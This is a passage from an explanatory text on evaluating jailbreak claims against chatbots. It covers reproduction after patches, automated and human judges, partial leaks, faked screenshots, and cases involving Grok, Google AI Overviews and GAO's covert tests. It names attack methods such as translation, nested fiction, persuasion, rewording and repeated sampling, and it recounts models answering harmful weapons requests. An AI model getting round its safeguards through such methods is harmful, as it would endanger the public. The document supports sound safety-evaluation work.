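*SmoothLLM* reports that the GPT-4 figure could not be reproduced, probably because OpenAI had patched the model. That is a reasonable guess, since the attack had drawn attention and the drop is large. But *SmoothLLM* ran the test only once, and none of these papers includes confirmation from OpenAI. The GPT-3.5 figure barely changed over the same two months, so if there was a patch, it didn't protect both models equally.

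The 57% in the last row comes from a test that used a different version of GPT-3.5, different requests and a different judge. Nobody can tell which of these changes affected the result, so it doesn't mean that GPT-3.5 became weaker. The paper does make its own conditions easy to copy. It gives the exact version of each model, the temperature, the length of the replies and the system prompts, and it fixes the seed for the GPT models.

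In Robey's 2024 dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a popular jailbreak template failed on every request to the GPT models, probably because OpenAI had patched it. Robey attributes some other low success rates to harder requests and a stricter judge, so a lower rate does not always mean the model was fixed.

*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tried four older attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of them worked on any of 50 requests. For two of the attacks, OpenAI's filters rejected the prompts before the model could answer, so those zeros don't measure the model's own refusals. The paper's own newer attack worked on 38% of the requests, according to one judge, but it was much less effective than on the models tested before the researchers disclosed it.

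After a fix, the developer may be unable to reproduce a failure that was real when a tester reported it. To check the original report, someone has to run the old version of the model with its old filters. For a commercial model, usually only the developer can do that.

### What the report leaves out

Even a long research paper may omit a detail that affects the result. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this by having AI agents rebuild 30 published attacks. One agent read the paper and wrote a plan, a second wrote the code, and a third checked the code against the plan. The agents could also consult the original code for 22 of the attacks, but had only the paper for the other eight. The researchers then ran each rebuilt attack on the same model and collection of requests as the original, with the same judge where possible, and compared its success rate with the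 original's.

On average, the rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. This average makes the match look closer than it was, because attacks that scored too high cancel out those that scored too low. The typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 above it.

The procedure also looked for mistakes only in rebuilt attacks that scored too low, not in those that scored too high. If an attack fell more than ten points short of its published rate, another agent looked for the cause and tried to fix it. This extra pass cut the average shortfall on the six worst cases from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without it, the overall average would probably have been one or two points below the published figures. That is still close, and most of the published rates seem to have been real.

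The past-tense rewording was one of the attacks that needed the extra pass. Its first rebuild fell more than ten points short of the 88% success rate that Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported for GPT-4o, and the final one reached 83.9%. The rebuild is a useful check on their result, and it also shows that an attack simple enough to describe in a sentence can lose ten points when someone else rebuilds it.

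Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks with and without the original code to measure how much it helped. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% from the paper alone. For one complicated attack, the difference was almost 49 percentage points. The papers mostly left out routine details, such as how many times the software retries after an error, how long a reply may be, how the messages are formatted, and what the default settings are. The rebuilt attacks with the largest gains over the published figures did better partly because they retried more reliably.

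These were research papers, whose readers expect a description of the method. A post on social media often has only one prompt and one reply. A single reply is also harder to confirm than a success rate over 50 or 100 requests, which averages out much of the luck. A second tester can get within a few percentage points of a published rate and still never see a particular reply again.

### What "could not reproduce" shows

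A failed reproduction is stronger evidence when it includes more attempts. Suppose the publisher's engineer initially sees a 50% chance that the reader's wording works 5% of the time and a 50% chance that it never works. Three refusals lower the probability that it works from 50% to 46%, and 59 refusals lower it to about 5%. This arithmetic is valid only if the engineer used the same version, settings and conversation as the reader. If the chatbot was updated between the two tests, 59 refusals are good evidence about the new version but almost no evidence about the old one.

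Two testers can also get different results by luck. Say the reader got the murderer's name in 4 of 20 attempts and the engineer in none of 20. If the true rate was the same for both, the reader would still get all four successes about 5% of the time. That is low enough to suspect that something differed between the two tests. To find out what, they can run both setups on the same day, many times each, and change one condition at a time until the results agree.

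One confirmed failure proves that the model can fail under those conditions, provided the testers agree that the answer counts as harmful. Later refusals don't disprove this and can only lower the estimated failure rate. Even a low rate can produce many harmful answers. If 100,000 people a day each send a similar request and the model fails on 0.1% of them, it gives 100 harmful answers a day.

A failed reproduction is still useful when the developer gives the details. Suppose the engineer writes that 100 attempts with the full conversation, on the version the reader used and from a new free account, produced 100 refusals. The reader can infer that the model probably complies less than 3% of the time under those conditions, and can look for what was different. If the engineer writes only "we could not reproduce this", the reader can't tell whether that means three attempts or 300, or which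 model refused.

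## When do testers agree that an answer is a failure?

Suppose the publisher's engineer gets exactly the reply the reader got: "I can't reveal the ending, but the murderer is a woman." Three of the novel's nine suspects are women. The reader calls the reply a failure because it rules out the other six, but the engineer calls it a refusal. A colleague says the reply did no harm because a newspaper review has already printed the murderer's name. Running the chatbot again won't settle their disagreement, since all three are judging the same reply.

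Researchers face this question thousands of times in a single study, so they usually leave the decision to an automated judge.

### What each kind of judge misses

The simplest way to judge a reply is to search it for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't". This method counts any reply without such a phrase as a success for the attacker, even if the reply is gibberish. It also counts a reply as a refusal when the model apologizes and then answers anyway. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a widely used set of jailbreak tests, reports that changing only the maximum reply length moved the attack success rate measured by phrase searches by up to 30%.

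A classifier learns from replies that people have labelled. It is fast, and anyone with a copy can reproduce its results, but it can mislabel replies unlike those it learned from.

A third kind of judge is a general-purpose language model that scores each reply against a written rubric. Souly, Lu and colleagues wrote such a rubric for *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) because they distrusted published success rates. One paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, but when Souly and colleagues tried it, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent.

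Their rubric asks whether the reply refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. With $r = 1$ for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and with the ratings for specificity $s$ and convincingness $c$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$(1-r) \times \frac{s+c}{2}$$

Say the judge rates the chatbot's hint 0.5 for specificity and 1 for convincingness. The hint scores 0 if the judge counts "I can't reveal the ending" as a refusal, and 0.75 if it doesn't. The rubric measures how convincing an answer is, not whether it is correct, so a judge unfamiliar with the novel may give full marks to a chatbot that confidently names the wrong suspect.

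To check the rubric, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies and used the median rating for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the search for refusal phrases scored replies 0.48 too high on average, and OpenAI's moderation filter scored them 0.16 too low. The rubric and the HarmBench classifier were both within about 0.01 of the human average, but their typical errors on a single reply were larger, at 0.08 and 0.09 respectively.

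Mu (2026) later found similar results in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, after testing six judges on two sets of replies that people had already labelled. The best judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It matched the human verdict on 92.3% of the first set, compared with 89.5% for the StrongREJECT rubric and 88.3% for the HarmBench classifier. JADES's developers built that set, which may have raised its score, but JADES also came first on the other set.

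Judges that gave a single overall verdict did worse. One of them was right about 85.5% of the second set, but a judge that counted no replies as successes would have been right 78% of the time, because only 73 of the 330 replies were real successes. More than a third of the replies that this judge counted as successes were failures according to the human labels.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. It tested four trained classifiers on replies to several kinds of attack. Human labelers had marked half of the replies as harmful, and on average the classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier, which did well in Mu's test, was right about only 45% of one Llama model's replies to plain requests.

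The choice of replies probably explains much of the difference. The people in this study labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out nearly all the ordinary refusals, which any judge gets right, and kept many harmless replies of the kind that software mistakes for harmful ones. The coin-flip result is therefore a judge's accuracy on hard cases, not its everyday accuracy. Hard cases still matter, because some attacks generate up to 10,000 replies to a request and count as successful if the judge flags just one. In one comparison, an attack of this type had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward.

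Using several judges does not always settle whether an answer is a failure. In the same study, the classifiers sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-message attacks, reports that two recent judge models gave success rates about 30% apart for the same target models.

### People disagree too

Researchers treat human verdicts as the standard for automated judges, but people also disagree about what is harmful. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

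$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), raters judging whether requests were harmful reached a kappa of 0.55. If each rater calls half the requests harmful, they agree on about 78% of them, compared with 50% by chance. The raters also reversed the original harmful-or-harmless label on 27.5% of the requests. These were deliberately borderline cases that a strong classifier had got wrong, so people would agree more often about ordinary ones.

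Agreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged how far a reply complied with a request, with instructions to ignore whether its content was correct. The researchers checked 90 of these labels and agreed with 95% of them. Raters in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers, had to judge harm and intent from the context of a whole task, and their agreement score was only 0.453.

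Ordinary labellers can tell that a reply reads like laboratory instructions, but they usually can't tell whether the instructions would work. That takes an expert, such as the biotechnology researcher who reviewed answers for NBC News. Most studies can't afford experts. Souly and colleagues, for example, spent their whole $2,500 research budget on ordinary labellers.

### Eight attacks and three judges

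Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge can change a study's results. They ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3) using the same 50 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection, so each attack had 150 chances to succeed. They used three judges: a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a larger Qwen3 model that followed the StrongREJECT rubric and counted any score above 0.5 as a success.

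| Type of attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Refinement by a second model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Computer-generated string | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Prompts evolved by computer | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
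| Example conversations | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Translation was the strongest attack according to the first two judges and the weakest according to the third. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's 50 final replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These replies contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help an attacker.

The judges can't be ranked from lenient to strict, because the classifier rated translation far higher than the rubric did but found no successes for nested fiction, where the rubric found 56. Without independent human labels for these replies, the table can't show which judge was right. The judges also didn't always score the same reply. When an attack produced several replies, the search for refusal phrases counted the attack as a success if any reply lacked such a phrase, the classifier scored one reply that another model had picked, and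 the rubric judge used the highest score among them.

A judge can reverse a ranking even if it is fairly accurate overall. Let $\alpha$ be an attack's true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and $f$ the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The reported rate is

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

A weaker attack can look stronger than a better one if its failures are harder to recognize. Suppose a judge recognizes 90% of real successes. One attack works 30% of the time, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of its failures, so its reported success rate is about 31%. A second attack works only 10% of the time, but the judge wrongly accepts 40% of its failures because the replies are garbled, so its reported success rate is 45%.

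### More attempts, more false alarms

The number and arrangement of attempts also changed the results. On Vicuna, repeated rewriting first beat nested fiction by 64% to 32%, according to the rubric judge, but rewriting had five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while nested fiction had a single reply. When Nguyen and colleagues gave nested fiction five replies and cut rewriting to one search of up to five rounds, nested fiction won by 66% to 16%. The cut removed four of rewriting's five starting points as well as most of its attempts, so the experiment can't show which loss mattered more.

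They also sent Llama 2 the 50 requests unchanged, 100 times each, at an ordinary temperature. With one try per request, none of the three judges had found a success. With 100 tries, the search for refusal phrases counted a success on every request, the classifier on 80% and the rubric judge on 50%. One researcher read the answers and put the figure at about 42%, though this was an informal check without fixed criteria.

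Mistakes by the judge can account for much of the gap. If a judge wrongly accepts just 1% of failed replies, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

A judge that correctly labels 99% of harmless replies could still report a 63% attack success rate for a model that never gives a harmful answer. Some replies that passed the search for refusal phrases were incoherent text containing words from the request. But the rubric and the manual check suggest that many of the failures were real, and that asking again can be enough to get past a small model's refusal training.

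The study covers only small models and 50 requests, and the researchers ran each experiment once. They hadn't checked the accuracy of their rubric judge, a Qwen3 model that also helped create some of the attacks. The exact percentages could easily change in a repeat, but the gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is far too large to be due to chance.

### Answers that give away part of the secret

A pass-or-fail judge has to group the chatbot's hint about the murderer with either a complete refusal or a full confession. In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) scored 3,312 tests of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both as pass-or-fail and on a four-level scale that gave partial answers partial credit. The attack success rate was 22.6% with pass-or-fail scoring and 52.7% with the four-level scale.

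The second figure is a weighted score that includes partial answers, so it can be above 50% even if fewer than half of the attacks got a full answer. If 20 of 100 replies give everything away and 60 give away half, the score is 50%. The score also depends on how much credit a partial answer gets. Still, the difference between the two figures shows that many replies counted as safe contained something the model should have withheld. An attacker can collect such pieces over several conversations.

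Researchers who score answers as pass or fail use different thresholds. Mu counted partial successes as successes. A study that counted them as failures could report a much lower success rate for the same replies.

### Does a wrong answer count?

Mazeika and colleagues count a reply as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked. If someone asks for a program that secretly records keystrokes, the attempt counts even if the code doesn't run. They want to measure whether the safeguards held, separately from the model's programming skill. Under the StrongREJECT rubric, a reply must give specific and convincing information to score well.

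The difference matters because some jailbreaks make answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested this by applying 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model retrained to stop refusing. Dolphin answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to damage answers the most. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found losses of up to 91%, but no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it damaged the answers. More capable models didn't have smaller losses.

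Newer evidence suggests the opposite answer to that last question. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's models, using multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning at full effort, lost an average of 7.7%, and only about 2% under the strongest attack. Many of the jailbreaks encoded the question, and the weaker models often failed to decode it.

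These researchers, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less useful, at least if the model is a strong one. Their scores come from the best of ten ways of asking each question, as a determined attacker might. Performance still fell more on questions that needed a lot of reasoning than on questions of recall.

### Does public information count?

Much of the material in jailbreak tests is already public. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could find a good answer to within an hour, so that answers would be easy to check and safe to publish. A perfect score on their test may therefore mean only that the model saved the attacker up to an hour of work.

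Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure how many requests a person could answer with a search engine. One of them spent ten minutes on Google trying to answer 20 random requests from each of several collections. This worked for 50% of the requests from AdvBench, the collection that Nguyen and colleagues used, but for none from a group of HarmBench requests that came with specific background material, such as a profile of the person to be deceived. Even when every fact is public, a model can help by picking out the relevant ones and fitting them to one person's situation.

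In July 2026, after the dispute with the US government over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. The scale considers how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of task it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. The comparison with existing tools is central, and a jailbreak that scores zero on it gets the lowest rating regardless of the other factors.

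Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would rate as severe. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same output would rate zero.

Public availability of the information can affect both sides of the inequality for deciding whether to answer, $(1-q)B > qH$. If a malicious user could find the information anyway, $H$ should include only the extra harm that the model's answer makes possible. But honest users could find it too, so their benefit $B$ also shrinks. If both fall by 90%, the inequality gives the same result as before, with less at stake. Public availability favours answering when it reduces $H$ by a larger proportion than $B$. It may not do so if the malicious user lacks the skill to find the information and put it together.

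### Any compliance, or only real help?

Counting any compliance as a failure has practical advantages. Labellers can apply the rule without knowing chemistry, and nobody has to test whether a dangerous recipe works. The rule also gives an early warning, since a safeguard that lets through broken code today may let through working code when the next model is better at programming. For some requests, the reply itself does the harm. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a harassing message doesn't have to be accurate or useful to hurt its recipient.

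The argument for counting only answers that give real help is that looser standards can mislead people about danger. A judge that counts any reply without an apology as a failure would have led developers to work on translation attacks that almost never produced a useful answer. Treating every public fact as a serious leak also pushes developers to make models refuse too much, and it can make it harder to spot the few reports that need attention the same day. However, counting only real help is harder, because someone has to know what a search engine would have found and what an expert could do with the answer.

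The first standard is better for testing whether a safeguard works, and the second is better for deciding how urgent a report is. It is a mistake to treat evidence for one as if it settled the other. A reader who gets the chatbot to name the murderer has shown that its safeguards failed, even if every newspaper has printed the name, but hasn't shown that the publisher lost any sales.

Developers often don't say which standard they use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that companies grade jailbreaks against private rubrics, which differ so much that a jailbreak one company rates as most serious may barely interest another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both reported jailbreaks to developers, so they have a stake in how companies grade these reports. They want companies to publish rubrics detailed enough for an outside expert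 to apply, and to let such an expert hear appeals.

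## What does a screenshot prove, and what would prove more?

An expert has to see an answer to grade it, but the public often sees only a screenshot of part of it. Suppose a reader posts a screenshot in which someone asks the publisher's chatbot who the murderer is, and the reply is "The gardener." The screenshot shows that these words were on a screen at some time, but not that the chatbot wrote them.

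Faking a screenshot takes no skill with image software. Web browsers include tools for inspecting a page that let users retype any text on it. The change appears only in the user's own copy and disappears when the page reloads, but a screenshot taken before then looks exactly like a real one. Even an expert will find no signs of editing in the image, because the faker changed the text before taking the screenshot.

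A genuine screenshot can mislead too. Earlier in the chat, the reader might have told the chatbot to answer "The gardener" whenever anyone asked who did it. If the reader crops out that message, the chatbot seems to have leaked a secret when it only followed an instruction. Many chat apps also let users save standing instructions that don't appear in the conversation.

A screenshot also rarely shows the system prompt, the exact model version, or how many attempts it took to get the reply, all of which a second tester needs to know.

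How much an image should change someone's mind depends on how likely it would be to appear if the failure had never happened. If $F$ means that the failure happened and $S$ means that a screenshot of it appeared, then

$$P(F \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(S \mid F)\,P(F) + P(S \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F)}$$

Suppose someone initially puts the chance of the failure at 20% and thinks a real failure would lead to a screenshot 90% of the time. If there is only a 3% chance that somebody would fake a screenshot, seeing one raises the probability of the failure to 88%. If the chance of a fake is 30%, the probability rises to only 43%. It takes only one person to produce a fake. A small publisher's chatbot may attract no fakers, but a product with hundreds of millions of users is likely to attract some.

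### Google's real and fake screenshots

In May 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews to everyone in the US. These are summaries that a language model writes for some web searches. Within about a week, people were sharing screenshots of strange and sometimes dangerous summaries. The summaries were mistakes, not jailbreaks, but the screenshots raised the same question of whether the system had really produced the text.

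On May 30, Google vice president Liz Reid replied in a company blog post, *AI Overviews*. She wrote of "a very large number of faked screenshots" and denied that summaries giving dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, or depression had ever appeared. But Google confirmed that other odd results were real. A search for how many rocks to eat had produced a summary based on a satirical article, which a geological software company had republished on its website. Google also acknowledged that some summaries had drawn on jokes in discussion forums, such as advice to stick cheese to pizza with glue.

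News organizations couldn't easily tell real screenshots from fake ones. Quartz reported the glue and rock answers in the same paragraph as a claim that AI Overviews had encouraged a depressed user to commit suicide. Google's denial about depression seems to cover the suicide claim. Absurdity was a poor test of whether a screenshot was fake, because the advice to eat rocks was real.

Google advised people who saw such screenshots to run the search themselves. This works for a fresh screenshot, but by the time Google gave the advice, it had made more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on summaries for nonsensical questions. Someone who then searched for how many rocks to eat and saw no summary would have learned almost nothing about whether the screenshot was real, because the changes could have removed a real summary.

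Google could make these distinctions because it had its own records of what the system had shown. Outsiders had to take its word, and Google had an obvious interest in calling the worst images fake. The denial may still be true, and the post is more believable because it also confirmed something embarrassing.

Google also reported that it found content that broke its policies in fewer than one in every 7 million unique searches that produced a summary. Screenshots can't supply such a rate, because people don't post the searches that go well. However, Google's rate counts only policy violations, so it may leave out summaries that were merely wrong, and outsiders can't check it.

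### An anonymous report about Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model on July 9, 2025. An anonymous tester tried it over the next two days and published a dated report on an internet forum. The tester reported getting answers to requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, illegal drugs, extremist propaganda and suicide. The report didn't cover malicious code, child safety or advanced work on biological weapons.

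The tester said the requests used no role-play, social engineering or gradual escalation. The most elaborate ones added a short instruction and a weak claim of educational purpose. The tester therefore argued that this wasn't a jailbreak, because the model had no real safeguards to get past.

The report contained excerpts of the replies, with the dangerous parts removed, and summaries of the model's reasoning. Some summaries described a request as dangerous or illegal, but the model still answered it. This resembles Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it.

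In an update on July 15, the tester wrote that xAI seemed to have added simple keyword filters for some subjects, but that these didn't stop any of the methods in the report. In a second update on July 16, the tester described a short conversation with a member of xAI's safety staff and said no further safeguards had appeared since.

Readers could check more of the report than they could of a screenshot, because it gave the test dates and the wording of several requests, which a subscriber could have tried. But the model's behaviour might have changed by then. According to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, xAI adjusted Grok 4's prompts soon after the release to fix unrelated problems. The company posted those changes publicly, so outsiders could see at least part of what had changed.

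Readers couldn't check how often the requests failed. The tester later mentioned wording one of them to be short and to work in the first message, which suggests some trial and error. Redacting the instructions was responsible, but it kept readers from judging whether the missing text was correct. The tester was anonymous, so readers couldn't consider the tester's record or employer when judging the claim.

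They couldn't check it against xAI's own tests either, because the company had released Grok 4 without a safety report. Nolan writes that xAI didn't respond to questions about one. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Such tests measure what a model can do, so even good results wouldn't have shown whether Grok 4 refused harmful requests.

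#### What xAI published later

About six weeks after the release, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) stated that the model refuses almost all harmful requests. xAI wrote requests that showed a clear intent to commit crimes and translated them into several languages, producing thousands in total. Another model graded the answers. The share of requests that Grok 4 answered was 0.00, both in the web app and through the API. Adding jailbreaks raised the share to 0.01 at most. Since xAI rounded to two decimal places, 0.00 could mean any share below 0.5%.

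These figures and the anonymous report could both be accurate, even though they seem to conflict. The model card describes the version available in August, while the tester used the one from July. xAI found that putting its refusal policy in the system prompt greatly reduced harmful answers, and that a warning about jailbreaks also helped. If the company added that text after July 11, the tester would have used a system with much weaker safeguards. The model card doesn't date the change, so this is only a possible explanation.

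The two tests may also have measured different things. xAI instructs Grok 4 to decline requests that show a clear intent to do serious harm, and built its test from such requests. Someone who claims an educational purpose may be hiding that intent or may not have it. A model could therefore do very well on xAI's test and still answer the kind of request the tester sent. On AgentHarm, a public test in which models carry out harmful tasks in several steps, the rate was 14%.

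Outsiders can't repeat xAI's main test, because the company keeps the requests private. It used the same kind of internal test again that November, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). The company's numbers are more informative than the tester's excerpts because they come from thousands of requests, but readers must take both on trust.

Evidence from a third party supports the tester's general claim. Microsoft ran its own evaluations of Grok 4, and its product page, *Grok 4*, warns of a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests than for other models Microsoft sells directly. Because Microsoft sells access to the model, it has little reason to exaggerate the warning. xAI also acknowledged that earlier versions of Grok had been willing to help with serious crimes. So Grok 4 probably had weak refusals at launch. But this evidence doesn't confirm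 any particular answer in the anonymous report or show how often the model gave such answers.

A claim can look better supported than it is when an official body repeats it. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI incidents. Its entry *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* (2025) covers another team's jailbreak of the same model, which is listed as an incident on the basis of news coverage. The entry helps readers find the original claim, but it isn't a second test of the jailbreak.

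### Screenshots of Grok 4.5

A similar dispute began a year later, after the company, by then called SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) covered on July 8, 2026. Within hours of the launch, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past the model's safeguards and posted screenshots, according to *Grok 4.5 Jailbreak Exposes the Limits of AI Safety Guardrails*, a blog post by the security vendor Penligent. The screenshots appeared to show prohibited answers on several dangerous subjects. They didn't show the number of attempts, the full conversations, the system prompt, or which version and product the jailbreaker had used.

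What a screenshot proves depends partly on which model version and product it shows. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated July 14, lists several ways people could use the model, including an API, coding tools, office software and several outside services. Each can have its own system prompt and filters. The company also states that it never silently switches users to another model. If that is true, it removes one common doubt about which model produced an answer.

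According to the model card, Grok 4.5 refuses the large majority of clearly harmful cyber requests. The screenshots don't contradict this, since a few images can show only that some requests got through. FAR.AI's test that summer is much better evidence, because most of its expert-designed jailbreaks were universal on Grok 4.5. FAR.AI didn't test the jailbreaker's own prompts, so the result doesn't show that the images are genuine, but it independently makes the claim behind them easy to believe.

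### Records that prove more

A tester who wants others to believe a report can keep better records. The table compares the main kinds.

| Record | What it can establish | Who can fake it | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared conversation link | The developer's website holds these messages and replies | The developer, or someone with control of its site | Saved memory, standing instructions, attempts in other chats |
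| Full transcript | What the tester says happened, in a form others can rerun | Anyone with a text editor | The system prompt and failed attempts |
| Screen recording | The order and timing of the steps | Someone with moderate technical skill | Anything done before or after filming |
| API log with request numbers | Settings and replies that the developer can look up | Anyone, until the developer checks the numbers | Requests the tester leaves out |
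| Repeated runs with counts | A failure rate under stated conditions | The tester | Runs the tester leaves out |
| Repeat by a trusted third party | Someone else got the failure too | The third party, at a cost to its reputation | The prompts, if the third party keeps them secret |
| Developer's own logs | What the system received and sent, and what its filters did | The developer | Anything the developer won't release |

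A shared link is the easiest improvement on a screenshot. Several chat apps let users publish a conversation as a page on the developer's own site. The developer's server supplies the text, so the user can't alter the chatbot's replies, and readers can see any earlier message that told the chatbot what to say. However, the user can delete the page, and the developer may remove it because the content is harmful. Readers then have only screenshots and a link that no longer works.

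A transcript is even easier to fake than a screenshot, but it is more useful because others can test it. Another tester can load the whole conversation into the same model and regenerate the last reply. The developer can search its records for the exact words. If the failure depended on earlier messages, a screenshot of the final exchange allows neither.

A screen recording makes the simplest fake, retyping text on the page, harder. The tester can reload the page on camera, which removes any retyped text, and then open the model's settings and scroll through the whole conversation. A recording can still be faked, because a browser add-on can reapply the false text after each reload. The recording also doesn't show how many attempts the tester made before starting it.

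API replies usually include a request number and the name of the model. Ordinary readers can't look up someone else's request number, but the developer can check it against stored requests. A match can be close to conclusive, because an invented number won't match any of them. The developer can only check while it still has the logs, so a tester who waits too long may lose the best evidence.

#### Honest counts and misleading ones

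Counts address the problem of hidden failures, but only if the tester reports every run. Suppose a wording gets the murderer's name 5% of the time. The reader tries it ten times, discards the results if fewer than two attempts work, and starts again. The chance that a set of ten contains at least two successes is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} - 10 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{9} \approx 8.6\%$$

Suppose a model fails on 5% of requests and a tester sends it 12 sets of ten. The tester has a 66% chance of getting at least one set with two or more failures. If the tester posts only that set, with a complete and genuine log of all ten requests, readers will infer a failure rate at least four times the real one. Testers can prevent this by announcing the number of attempts, the wording and the rule for judging a reply in advance, so that readers can check whether they kept to the plan.

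Developers could publish comparable numbers themselves. After testing 15 models, Cisco recommended that customers ask developers how often each type of attack succeeds against every new model, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A reader who saw a screenshot of a paraphrased request could then look up how often that type of rewording worked. The rate would still come from the developer, so outsiders would need an auditor or access to the test to confirm it.

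#### Someone else who can check

A third party that reproduces a failure can settle doubts that no recording can. If a university laboratory opens a new account, sends the reader's conversation to the publisher's chatbot and gets the murderer's name, the reader almost certainly didn't invent the failure. The laboratory doesn't have to publish the prompt, but its report is more credible if it chose the test itself, reports failed attempts and doesn't depend on either side for money. xAI has promised more third-party evaluations, but their value will depend on those conditions.

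The developer's logs can provide more information than any other record. They can show the full conversation, the model version, the hidden instructions and whether a classifier flagged the request. They may also show how many times the same account had tried before. The developer can use the logs to expose a fake screenshot, but it can also stay silent if they show that the failure was real.

A developer's confirmation is most convincing when it embarrasses the developer. In February 2025, users pointed out a problematic line in Grok's system prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer, Babuschkin, acknowledged the line and said the company had reverted it at once. His acknowledgement made it unnecessary to check the users' images for signs of editing. A denial is less convincing, and sceptics would have little reason to accept one unless an outsider with access to the logs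 confirmed it.

A responsible tester can't publish the full transcript of a test if it contains dangerous content. On the day of the test, the tester can instead publish the transcript's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, and later give the transcript to an expert. Changing a single letter of the file changes the code, and finding another file with the same code is practically impossible, so the expert can recompute the code to confirm that the file hasn't changed since. The hash doesn't prove that a model wrote the text, because a tester can also hash a forgery.

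### The US government's covert tests

In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO released the results that November in *Artificial Intelligence*. Its earlier briefing, *Malicious Use of Generative AI*, had only passed on other researchers' claims.

GAO chose two scenarios after talking to experts: building a homemade bomb to cause mass casualties, and attacking the electrical grid to cause economic harm. According to a news site's summary, Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO picked the four most used platforms and randomly assigned each one a scenario and a letter from A to D. GAO presented the results using the letters instead of the platforms' names.

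All four platforms produced an attack plan in under 12 hours. GAO's prompts first triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. The investigators then got past the safeguards with common techniques. A screenshot of a finished plan would not have shown the safeguards, so viewers might have concluded that the platforms had none.

Few jailbreak studies check a model's output as thoroughly as GAO did in the test described in ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department, to check whether the plans were feasible.

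GAO was concerned that the platforms combined existing information into workable plans within hours, when doing so might otherwise take weeks or months. By the stricter standard that counts only real help, the failures are serious because of the time saved. Measuring that time precisely would require a comparison with people making the same plans without AI.

#### How much weight the tests can bear

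GAO is easier to trust than an anonymous tester because it is a nonpartisan agency with a reputation to protect, it doesn't sell AI or AI security, and its staff answer publicly for the findings. Because it tested covertly, the companies couldn't prepare for its investigators or give them special treatment. GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. In the replies ABC News describes, the companies said they continually test and update their safeguards and had improved them since the spring. The article mentions no company that disputed the results.

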